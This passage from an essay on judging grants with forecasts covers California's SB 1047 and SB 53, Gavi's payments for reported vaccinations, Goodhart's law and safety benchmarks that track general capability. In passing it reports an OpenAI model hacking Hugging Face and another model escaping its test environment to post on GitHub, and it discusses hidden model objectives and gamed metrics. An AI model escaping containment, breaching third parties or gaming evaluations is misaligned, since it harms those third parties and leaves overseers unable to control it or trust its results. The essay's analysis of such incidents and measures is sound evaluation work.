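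The 6% matters to anyone who copies a question from one site to another. Polymarket's question was whether the bill would become law. The Metaculus version, reproduced in Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, required the governor to sign it. If Newsom had let the deadline pass without signing or vetoing the bill, it would have become law, and Polymarket would have resolved its question "yes" while the Metaculus question, read literally, would have resolved "no". Polymarket's rules also kept its question open after a veto in case the legislature overrode it. According to Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* (2024), 519 traders exchanged about $554,000 on the Polymarket question.

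Another Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, would resolve "yes" only if the law was "substantively similar" to the bill and had not been gutted. This condition is closer to what an advocate cares about, but it leaves a lot to the resolver's judgment, such as whether a version without audits would count.

Forecasters were less sure about the following year. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47% on June 8, 2025. By September 13, the day after the Assembly vote, it had risen only to 52%, and it resolved "yes" on October 4. The veto gave traders good reason for doubt, but SB 53 drew on advice the governor had requested, so 52% looks low. The market was also tiny. Its most successful trader earned 417 units of play money, so traders had little incentive to research the bill. A funder who wants to use a market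 as a baseline for its own forecasts should check how much money or effort traders put into it.

### Four predictions a funder could have made

Suppose a funder gave money to one of SB 1047's sponsors in March 2024 and recorded four predictions. I invented the predictions' wording and probabilities.

| Constructed prediction | Invented probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By September 30, 2024, the governor will sign SB 1047. | 40% | False |
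| By December 31, 2025, California will enact a law mainly about catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. | 50% | True, September 29, 2025 |
| On January 31, 2026, California law will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. | 45% | True |
| By September 30, 2026, OpenAI will change how it tests, monitors or releases models and publicly give a California AI law as a reason. | 15% | False, on the public evidence |

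A funder whose only prediction was that the governor would sign SB 1047 would have recorded a failure in 2024 and might have stopped paying for the campaign. Yet two of the bill's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (by then called Encode), went on to sponsor SB 53. The veto message led to the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53.

The veto still had a downside. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the hack, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor appointed under SB 1047 would not have needed OpenAI's permission, though the bill's audits might have missed the problem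 too.

**Any frontier AI law.** This prediction came true because it allowed for the campaign changing its route, but it would also have counted a very weak law as a full success. The 2025 Manifold market was even looser, because it accepted a law focused on "AI safety or AI regulation". Instead of a yes-or-no question, a funder could ask, "How many of these six provisions of SB 1047 will be in California law on December 31, 2025?" Using the six rows of the comparison above, the answer is three if weaker versions count (safety plans, incident reports and CalCompute) and perhaps none if they don't. The officer would have to decide in advance whether weaker versions count and whether audits should get more weight than a computing cluster.

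**Published frameworks.** The prediction is true because the duty exists, whether or not companies fulfill it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

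A better version is "By March 31, 2026, each of five named developers will have published a framework and every risk assessment that the framework promises for models released since January 1." This prediction needs a named resolver, because a company and its critics will disagree about what a framework promises.

Nobody outside the government can yet check a prediction of how many incidents developers will report to the state. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first summary until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Even then, a count of zero could mean that no incidents occurred, that companies didn't report them, or that the definition of an incident excluded the ones that occurred.

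The definition is easy to misread. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the definition as including model behavior that materially risks "loss of control over the system". A forecaster who relied on that phrase would probably have expected the July escape to count. An officer writing a prediction about a law should copy the definition from the statute and test it on two or three imagined incidents.

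**A changed practice.** The officer would have had to write "a California AI law" in this prediction instead of "SB 1047", because a forecast about the effects of a vetoed bill can't resolve usefully. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But that is a change in lobbying, not in practice. Constantin reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules, but because of the hack. OpenAI does not seem to have credited a California law with any change in how it tests, monitors or releases models.

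OpenAI's request was also fairly narrow. It covered conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, as in the Hugging Face hack. It would probably not cover another incident OpenAI disclosed that week, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An officer who counted the request as proof of influence would need to ask what the company had proposed to leave out.

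Even a clear statement from OpenAI would not have settled whether the law caused the change. Wiener described SB 1047 as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. If that is right, a company could comply fully by doing only what it would have done anyway. The law might still prevent a company from dropping a commitment later, but that effect would appear only when the company wanted to drop it.

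### Whose law is it?

All of these predictions are about California, but the funder paid only one organization there. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that no single group or campaign is responsible for a successful policy change, although many will present themselves as the decisive force. Their example is the American health care reform of 2010, which followed decades of research, failed bills, state experiments and grassroots campaigns.

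SB 53 had a legislator, three sponsors, a governor and his expert group behind it. Suppose all three sponsors of a bill campaign for it, but it needs only two to pass. If any one had dropped out, the bill would still have passed, so no sponsor made a difference alone. If the bill needed all three, it would have failed without each of them, so each could claim the whole law, and the claims would add up to 300%. Dividing the credit equally gives each sponsor a third in both cases, but a funder deciding whether to support the third sponsor should do so only in the second.

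The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but is not listed as a sponsor of SB 53, while the Secure AI Project is listed only on SB 53. A funder of the Center could argue that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible, and it may well have. A funder of the Secure AI Project could say that its grantee helped pass the bill that became law. No document can show how much credit each deserves for SB 53, because that depends on what would have happened in 2025 if nobody had introduced SB 1047.

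Attribution is also difficult outside California. *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But New York's bill was already under way when Newsom signed SB 53 (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). New York's final version may have borrowed from California's, but a funder of the California campaign can't take credit for all of New York's law.

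Campaigners, unlike charities that run clinics, face opponents who study their methods and adapt. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom against SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it hypothetical. Technology companies later put millions of dollars into a last effort to stop SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. An approach that worked once may fail the next time, so a forecast based on the success rate of similar campaigns can quickly go out of date.

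Teles and Schmitt warn that a modest law can also backfire, because politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem while campaigners run out of energy. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the veto in 2026, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53. But the spokesperson also said the state had designed SB 53 to be updated, and *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had by then signed new bills relating to independent audits. Those bills may not require any developer to be audited, but the state was still legislating on the subject.

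**A cause can stay off the political agenda for decades and then move within weeks.** In an interview published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared this to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. He said advocates must have a bullet ready, but whether the chamber comes round is mostly chance. The pair's 2011 article contrasts health care reform with the campaign for a carbon cap-and-trade law. Both campaigns were enormous and had similar strategies in many ways, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. A funder who had predicted milestones for coalitions, reports and allies might have marked both campaigns as on track.

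The verdict on a grant can therefore depend on the date of the review. An officer who reviewed this one in December 2024 would have seen a vetoed bill, and one who reviewed it in October 2025 would have seen a landmark law. By August 2026, an officer would have seen that the law did not cover the most serious known incident.

Congress could still override SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. According to the background to a Manifold market on the question (2025), the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025 and the Senate removed it that July. Teles and Schmitt recommend judging a reform over the longest feasible period, which suggests a prediction like "On January 1, 2029, California will still require large developers to publish safety frameworks (70%)."

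### Judging the organization

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should mostly evaluate advocates instead of campaigns, asking whether a group can notice an opening, change its plans, keep good people and win policymakers' trust. They would also have funders spread money across many groups, accept numerous failures, and judge the whole portfolio over a long period. Their evaluator would work like an intelligence analyst, who knows the people involved and weighs unreliable sources against one another.

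This approach suits the California case, because a funder who asked in late 2024 whether Encode was still capable and trusted would have had a better guide to 2025 than one who asked only about the veto. The funder can turn part of that judgment into a prediction: "In June 2026, at least five of eight named legislative aides will list the grantee among the three groups whose advice on AI bills they use most (60%)." The eight should come from offices on both sides of the vote. Other advocates are worse judges because they tend to be harsh on rivals for the same money and generous to friends.

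A verdict based on an officer's feel for politics is very hard to prove wrong. The officer closest to a grantee is usually the one who recommended it, and can go on saying "they have great strategic capacity" however many bills fail. Judging the whole portfolio doesn't solve this quickly either. If a funder makes twenty advocacy grants and expects 10% of them to contribute to a major law, there is a 12% chance that none will. If the true rate is 5%, the chance is 36%. Twenty straight failures would therefore be only three times as likely at a 5% rate as at a 10% rate, and it could take a decade to observe them.

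Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King, writing for the Walton Family Foundation in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argued for firmer measures. The foundation requires advocacy grantees to state who will do what, by when, how much will change and how anyone will know. These are most of the parts of a resolvable prediction. For a 2011 grant to the New Teacher Project, the foundation expected a report on teacher quality to attract press coverage and then downloads. US education secretary Arne Duncan also cited the report, as he had cited the group's earlier one.

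Those measures do hold a grantee accountable, but they provide little evidence about policy. Teles calls report downloads a "vanity metric". Duncan's citation of the report is better evidence because he had power over schools, but politicians often quote research that supports what they already intended to do. To learn more from the citation, the foundation would have needed to record beforehand how likely it thought Duncan was to support the same reforms without the report.

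Walton's practice of letting grantees amend their measures is more useful. The New Teacher Project changed its question, audience and recommendations after its early findings, and a good evaluation should allow that. But if a new target replaces the old one, the funder loses its record of what it first expected. After the veto, the officer in the constructed example should have kept the first prediction, marked it "false", and added a new one, dated October 2024, about a bill in 2025.

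Evaluators who replied to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review described a middle way, in which they help clients write down their assumptions about how change will happen and check which ones were wrong as the work proceeds. For California, one assumption was that the governor would accept audits if the legislature did. The officer could have given that a probability in March 2024, and the veto would have been a reason to lower it. Another framework, in the *Assessing Advocacy* article that followed, lists nine conditions for a campaign, including effective champions and favorable timing. A funder could forecast each one at the start and later see which it had misjudged.

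Forecasts could also test the officer whose judgment Teles and Schmitt want funders to trust. Before each legislative session, the officer could predict which bills will reach the governor, which provisions will survive and whether he will sign, and then compare the results with market prices from the same dates. Someone who knows Sacramento well should do better than a play-money market whose top trader wins only 417 units. A good score would not prove that the officer picks good grantees, but repeated surprises would be a reason to doubt the officer's judgment about who influences the legislature.

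## Payment for reported results: Gavi's vaccination grants and AI safety benchmarks

Unlike the funders described so far, Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries buy and deliver vaccines, paid grantees according to the results they reported. Starting in 2000, it paid governments for each additional child they said they had vaccinated. Researchers could later check the official counts against independent household surveys in the same countries. An AI safety team whose renewal depends on a benchmark score has a similar incentive to raise that score.

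### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi called the scheme Immunisation Services Support. For two years, a country received money to invest in its vaccination program. From the third year, it received $20 for each additional infant given a third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP3) compared with a baseline year, according to *The Accuracy and Quality of Immunisation Information Systems* by Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues.

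The count came from the country's own records, so the health ministry was both the grantee and, in effect, the resolver. Gavi has said its board chose this knowingly in 2000. The board wanted figures quickly and preferred to strengthen governments' records rather than build a parallel system.

To collect the reward, a country also had to pass an audit. Two outside consultants worked with two members of the national vaccination program for two weeks. They drew four districts at random, then six clinics in each, and recounted the DTP3 doses in the clinics' original records. A country passed if the recount, after weighting, was at least 80% of the number the clinics had reported to the district. Between 2002 and 2005, 21 of 41 countries failed.

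A country could overstate its vaccinations by 25% and still pass the audit. Suppose it vaccinated 500,000 infants in the baseline year and reported that correctly, then vaccinated 500,000 again in the audited year but reported 625,000. The auditors would trace 80% of the reported doses, so the country would pass and earn $2.5 million for 125,000 vaccinations that never happened. Because Gavi paid for the increase, a moderate error in the total could account for the whole reward. The auditors also compared one set of paperwork with another, so they couldn't catch a health worker who recorded a dose without giving it.

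### What the household surveys showed

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., Lancet, 2008) estimated DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 using surveys that ask families which vaccines their children have had. In the 51 countries that received the payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 million to 9.2 million).

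At $20 a child, Gavi would have paid about $150 million based on the survey figure. It had paid $290 million, so the surveys did not support about 48% of the payments, or between 37% and 60% given the uncertainty. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) reports that six countries overstated their increase fourfold, ten by more than twofold, and 23 by less than twofold, while eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100% while surveys put it near 50%.

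Surveys usually show lower vaccination coverage than official records, so a gap alone is weak evidence about the payments' effect. But Lim and colleagues found that the gap within countries widened by a statistically significant amount when the payments began, after controlling for differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them.

### How much of the gap was Gavi's doing?

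Gavi suspended the payments while outside experts reviewed the data, but it disputed the size of the problem. Its *Immunisation Services Support (ISS) update* put the possible overpayment at $30 million to $40 million, to eight countries. Gavi objected that the researchers had included two countries that never received a reward, had mixed the early investment money with the rewards, and had filled large gaps in the survey data with a statistical model. The objection about mixing is plausible, since 13.9 million children at $20 each comes to $278 million, not $290 million. But Gavi based its own figure on World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimates, which rely partly on what countries report. If inflated counts had raised those estimates too, Gavi's method would have missed part of the overpayment.

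Other critics doubted the surveys, in which many mothers answer from memory. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) pointed out that the analysis showed only that mothers were about 70% consistent with themselves, not that they were accurate. It also asked why an official who wanted more money would understate the increase, as eight countries had. David Bishai called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a Lancet commentary quoted in HealthDay's *Independent Audit of Global Child Immunizations Urged*.

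Better evidence came six years later from measles vaccination, which the scheme didn't reward. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) compared official and survey coverage for DTP3 and measles. After the payments began, the ratio of official to survey coverage rose for DTP3 and stayed flat for measles. Mothers may well forget one of three DTP3 doses more easily than a single measles shot, but there is no reason for that difference to have grown in 2000. Weak record-keeping would also have affected both vaccines. The comparison strongly suggests that the payments distorted the reported coverage, though it doesn't show how much money was involved.

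It also doesn't show that anyone lied. Gavi found no misuse of funds, and inflated figures can come from clinics that count doses delivered instead of doses given, or from staff under pressure to meet a supervisor's target. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) describes a related case in primary schools. When governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrollment figures diverged from survey estimates, and schools misled their own national governments. An honest grantee can pass on someone else's inflated number in the same way. The team with the invented test for hidden objectives would learn mostly from the developers' own staff how seriously the developers had used it.

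### The redesigned payments

In March 2009 the outside experts advised Gavi to keep paying for performance, but to calculate the rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates and to reward the proportion of children vaccinated as well as the number. Gavi then resumed payments to all but seven countries, according to its *Update on Immunisation Services Support (ISS)*.

Gavi's board approved a new payment scheme in November 2011. *Protecting children from harm* (Harris) explains that each country would receive part of its money as a fixed payment. Countries that started with less than 90% coverage would also earn $20 for each additional child with DTP3 and $20 for each additional child with a first measles dose. Those already at 90% or more would earn 40% of their possible total for keeping DTP3 coverage up, and another 40% if at least nine in ten districts reached 80%. *GAVI Moves on Better Data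 Verification* (McQueston 2014) reports that new rules in 2014 required countries to conduct two household surveys every five years and explain any gap above 5% between coverage estimates.

These changes reduced how much a country could earn from a false report, but they didn't correct the data. A 2018 review, Gavi's *Annex*, found that 45% of Tanzania's districts reported DTP3 coverage above 100% in 2017, probably because the population figures were wrong. Over the previous two years, Tanzania had qualified for $1.6 million for even coverage across districts, a measure that depends on those figures.

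The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* tracked how much WHO and UNICEF corrected countries' own figures across all vaccines. The average correction for low-income countries was less than one percentage point in 1999 and six points downward by 2017. The researchers don't know why, and a change in WHO and UNICEF's standards could explain some of it. Still, this trend is not what one would expect if the redesign had fixed the problem.

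### Four ways a measure can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The types need different fixes. Suppose the funder of the invented test ties renewal to a number.

*Regressional* failure happens because scores reflect luck as well as skill, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. The funder might run ten teams' tests on the same 20 models and renew the grant of the team that finds the most hidden objectives. If luck and skill contribute equally to the differences in scores, a winner scoring 12 points above average is probably only about 6 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest type to beat, because a funder that knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

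*Extremal* failure happens when a measure that works in the ordinary range stops working far outside it. The invented grant's milestone requires results on at least 20 models. A team that covers 40 has probably done more useful work than one that covers 20. But if the funder paid per model, a team might cover 2,000 by spending a few minutes each on tiny models that nobody deploys.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a mathematical version, in which the measure *M* is the true goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting for a high *M* does little harm. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of *G*, then among the top scores, *G* tends to fall as *M* rises. In that case, the funder should worry more about a count of 2,000 models than a count of 40.

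*Causal* failure happens when a measure is correlated with the goal but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Developers may cite good tests more often in their safety reports, because a good test is more likely to find something worth reporting. If the funder rewards citations, the team could offer to write the relevant paragraph for each developer, which would raise citations without improving the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from machine learning. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers are long, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

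*Adversarial* failure happens when someone games the measure on purpose. If the funder rewards the share of hidden objectives that the test finds, the team can implant objectives it already knows its test will catch. The team can do this without lying, because the milestone lets it choose its own models. Discounting for luck doesn't prevent this, so the funder needs somebody else to choose the models.

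### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A funder could try to avoid these problems by using an established public benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions or tasks for AI models. But many benchmarks described as safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

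The researchers scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then measured how well the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

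| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
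| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

If the combined score explains 71% of the variation, a typical test of general ability should correlate about 84% with it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that, so they rank models almost the same way as an ordinary ability test. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, predicted the scores on both about equally well. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model *knows* about ethics correlate strongly with general ability, while tests of what it tends to *do* may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

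The Brier score has the same weakness. When Ren and colleagues used it to compare language models on a general-knowledge test, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration alone. A model can improve its Brier score by knowing more answers as well as by judging better how sure to be, just as a grant officer's score depends partly on how hard the questions are.

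The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest in the published list is far behind current ones, so individual figures may have changed. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A property can also be important when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the cause. A high correlation matters to a funder because it suggests that the score would have risen without the grant.

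Laboratory scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to general ability. For example, the *AuditBench* tools often failed to help an AI agent.

### How a grantee could succeed without making anything safer

Suppose a funder pays a team to make language models more truthful and predicts, "By December 31, 2028, a model trained with the team's method will score at least 80% on a public truthfulness benchmark, up from 60% today (55%)." In 2028 the team applies its method to a newer and larger model, which scores 81%, so the prediction comes true. But the new model might have scored 79% without the method, in which case the team contributed 2 points and the company that built the larger model contributed 19. The funder could then renew the grant for a method that does almost nothing, even though nobody cheated.

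Conversely, a team whose method does reduce sycophancy might still see its score fall between 2026 and 2028, because sycophancy has grown worse as models have become more capable.

Comparing the same model with and without the method solves most of this: "By December 31, 2028, an outside laboratory will apply the team's method to three models of its own choosing, and their truthfulness scores will rise by an average of at least 8 points while their scores on a general-knowledge test rise by no more than 1 (35%)." The general-knowledge condition is there to rule out a method that simply makes the models better at answering questions. The drawback is that a method that made models more truthful would still fail if it also raised their general-knowledge scores by more than 1 point.

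The invented test for hidden objectives needs a similar control. If an AI agent uses the test to investigate models, a better agent will find more hidden objectives even if the test never changes. The funder should compare how many hidden objectives the same agent finds with and without the test.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A funder could ask applicants for that figure before agreeing to any score. Advice alone may not be enough. The paper that introduced the BBQ bias benchmark made clear that the half of the benchmark in which the facts are spelled out was included only for comparison. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported that half as a safety result anyway, though its correlation with capability is 77%.

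### Remedies and their costs

**Independent measurement** has the best evidence behind it, at least for finding the problem. Without household surveys, nobody would have known that the official counts had drifted. It is less clear whether independent measurement also makes reports more honest, a doubt that McQueston and her co-author Victoria Fan raised about Gavi's 2014 rules. Surveys are also infrequent and have errors of their own. McQueston and Fan cite World Bank experience as evidence that independent checks aren't overly expensive. For the invented grant, the funder could pay another laboratory to implant objectives in ten models that the team has never seen. If that cost $40,000, it would be 4% of the grant. In a small field, finding a laboratory that is neither a friend nor a rival of the team would be harder than paying for one.

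The evidence on random audits is mixed. Gavi's audits found serious faults at modest cost, and all six countries that failed an audit and were audited again did better the second time. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* reports that record-keeping improved in nine countries that were audited twice. But neither study had a comparison group, and countries selected for a bad result tend to do better the next time by chance alone. In five of the six countries, the uncertainty ranges of the two audits overlapped. The audits also failed to stop the overpayments.

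An AI funder could copy Gavi's sampling and use a stricter standard. If the team's results on 3 of its 20 models are wrong, rechecking 5 at random has a 60% chance of including at least one of them, and rechecking 10 has an 89% chance. Rerunning the test matters more than how many models are rechecked, because a recheck of the team's own logs would repeat the weakness of Gavi's audits. *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* explains that pay-for-performance health schemes commonly deal with this by interviewing patients as well as reading clinic records. The equivalent for an AI funder is to call the developers' engineers.

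**Separating scoring from renewal** means that the funder records and scores its predictions but decides on further funding some other way. The measles figures are indirect evidence for this approach, because the same health systems reported both vaccines and over-reporting grew only for the one that earned money. The drawback is that a score with no consequences is easy to neglect, as the many unresolved predictions at Open Philanthropy showed. The pressure to inflate results will also shift to whatever the funder uses to decide renewal. A panel's opinion of the work is harder to inflate than a count, but a team can still try to win over the panel.

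**Keeping predictions from the grantee** is supported by reasoning but not by evidence. A team that doesn't know the funder is counting developers' safety reports can't tailor its work to them. But the secret may last for only one grant, because the funder's questions at renewal reveal it. The funder also loses the grantee's help in spotting badly worded predictions, and a team that learns it was denied money over a hidden target would have good reason to be angry. Secrecy is better suited to predictions that test the officer's judgment than to conditions for payment.

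**Using several measures at once** helps only if the measures would go wrong in different ways. Gavi did this after 2011, and there is no good evidence that it worked. Its measures for DTP3, measles and district coverage all depended partly on clinic records and population estimates, so one bad census could distort all three. A truthfulness score and a test of general knowledge are a better combination, because the obvious way to inflate the truthfulness score is to use a more capable model, which would also raise the general knowledge score. Each extra measure takes time to define and check, and distracts a small team from its research.

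### The case for telling grantees what counts

Hiding the target can also make the work worse, because people often do better when they know what their work is for. Ruth Levine argued in the Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) that readers should not take the Lancet study as an indictment of performance payments. In her view, these payments need suitable targets, well-judged incentives, terms both sides fully understand, and verification both sides trust, and Gavi had fallen short on verification.

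Household surveys, which did not determine the payments, also showed a rise in vaccination. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used these surveys to estimate that Gavi's support raised DTP coverage by 8.2 percentage points, with a range of 2.5 to 14.0. Harris, writing as part of Gavi, describes how the rural Tanzanian district of Mpwapwa used $13,000 of reward money to train health workers, repair vaccine refrigerators and buy bicycles. In the 2018 review, officials in Tanzania and Laos said that the prospect of a reward had made their governments take vaccination more seriously.

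This supports explicit targets less than it seems to. The officials were talking about a scheme that paid their own programs. The survey estimate covers all of Gavi's help, including the vaccines, and measles coverage rose by 11.2 points although the original scheme paid nothing for it. So the money, vaccines and attention may have mattered more than the $20. Some of the effort a target produces also goes into reporting. One Tanzanian interviewee said that districts had improved their reporting to qualify, which is useful if the reports are accurate.

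The argument for openness with research grantees is partly about fairness and partly practical. A team that knows the funder cares about release decisions may spend its last six months helping developers use the test instead of writing another paper, as it might if it had to guess. Trevor Levin at Coefficient Giving makes a habit of agreeing on success criteria with grantees for the same reason.

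The funder can share the purpose and method of measurement without sharing the exact evaluation. It could tell the team in January 2027 that an outside laboratory will run the finished test on unfamiliar models in late 2028, compare an agent's results with and without the test, and count false alarms against it. The team would then know what a good test has to do, and the most reliable way to score well would be to build one. The laboratory would have to make new models for every round, because once a set is public, other teams can tune their tools to it. This is a continuing expense, but a funder with ten similar grants could use the same models for all of them if it tested every team in the same month.
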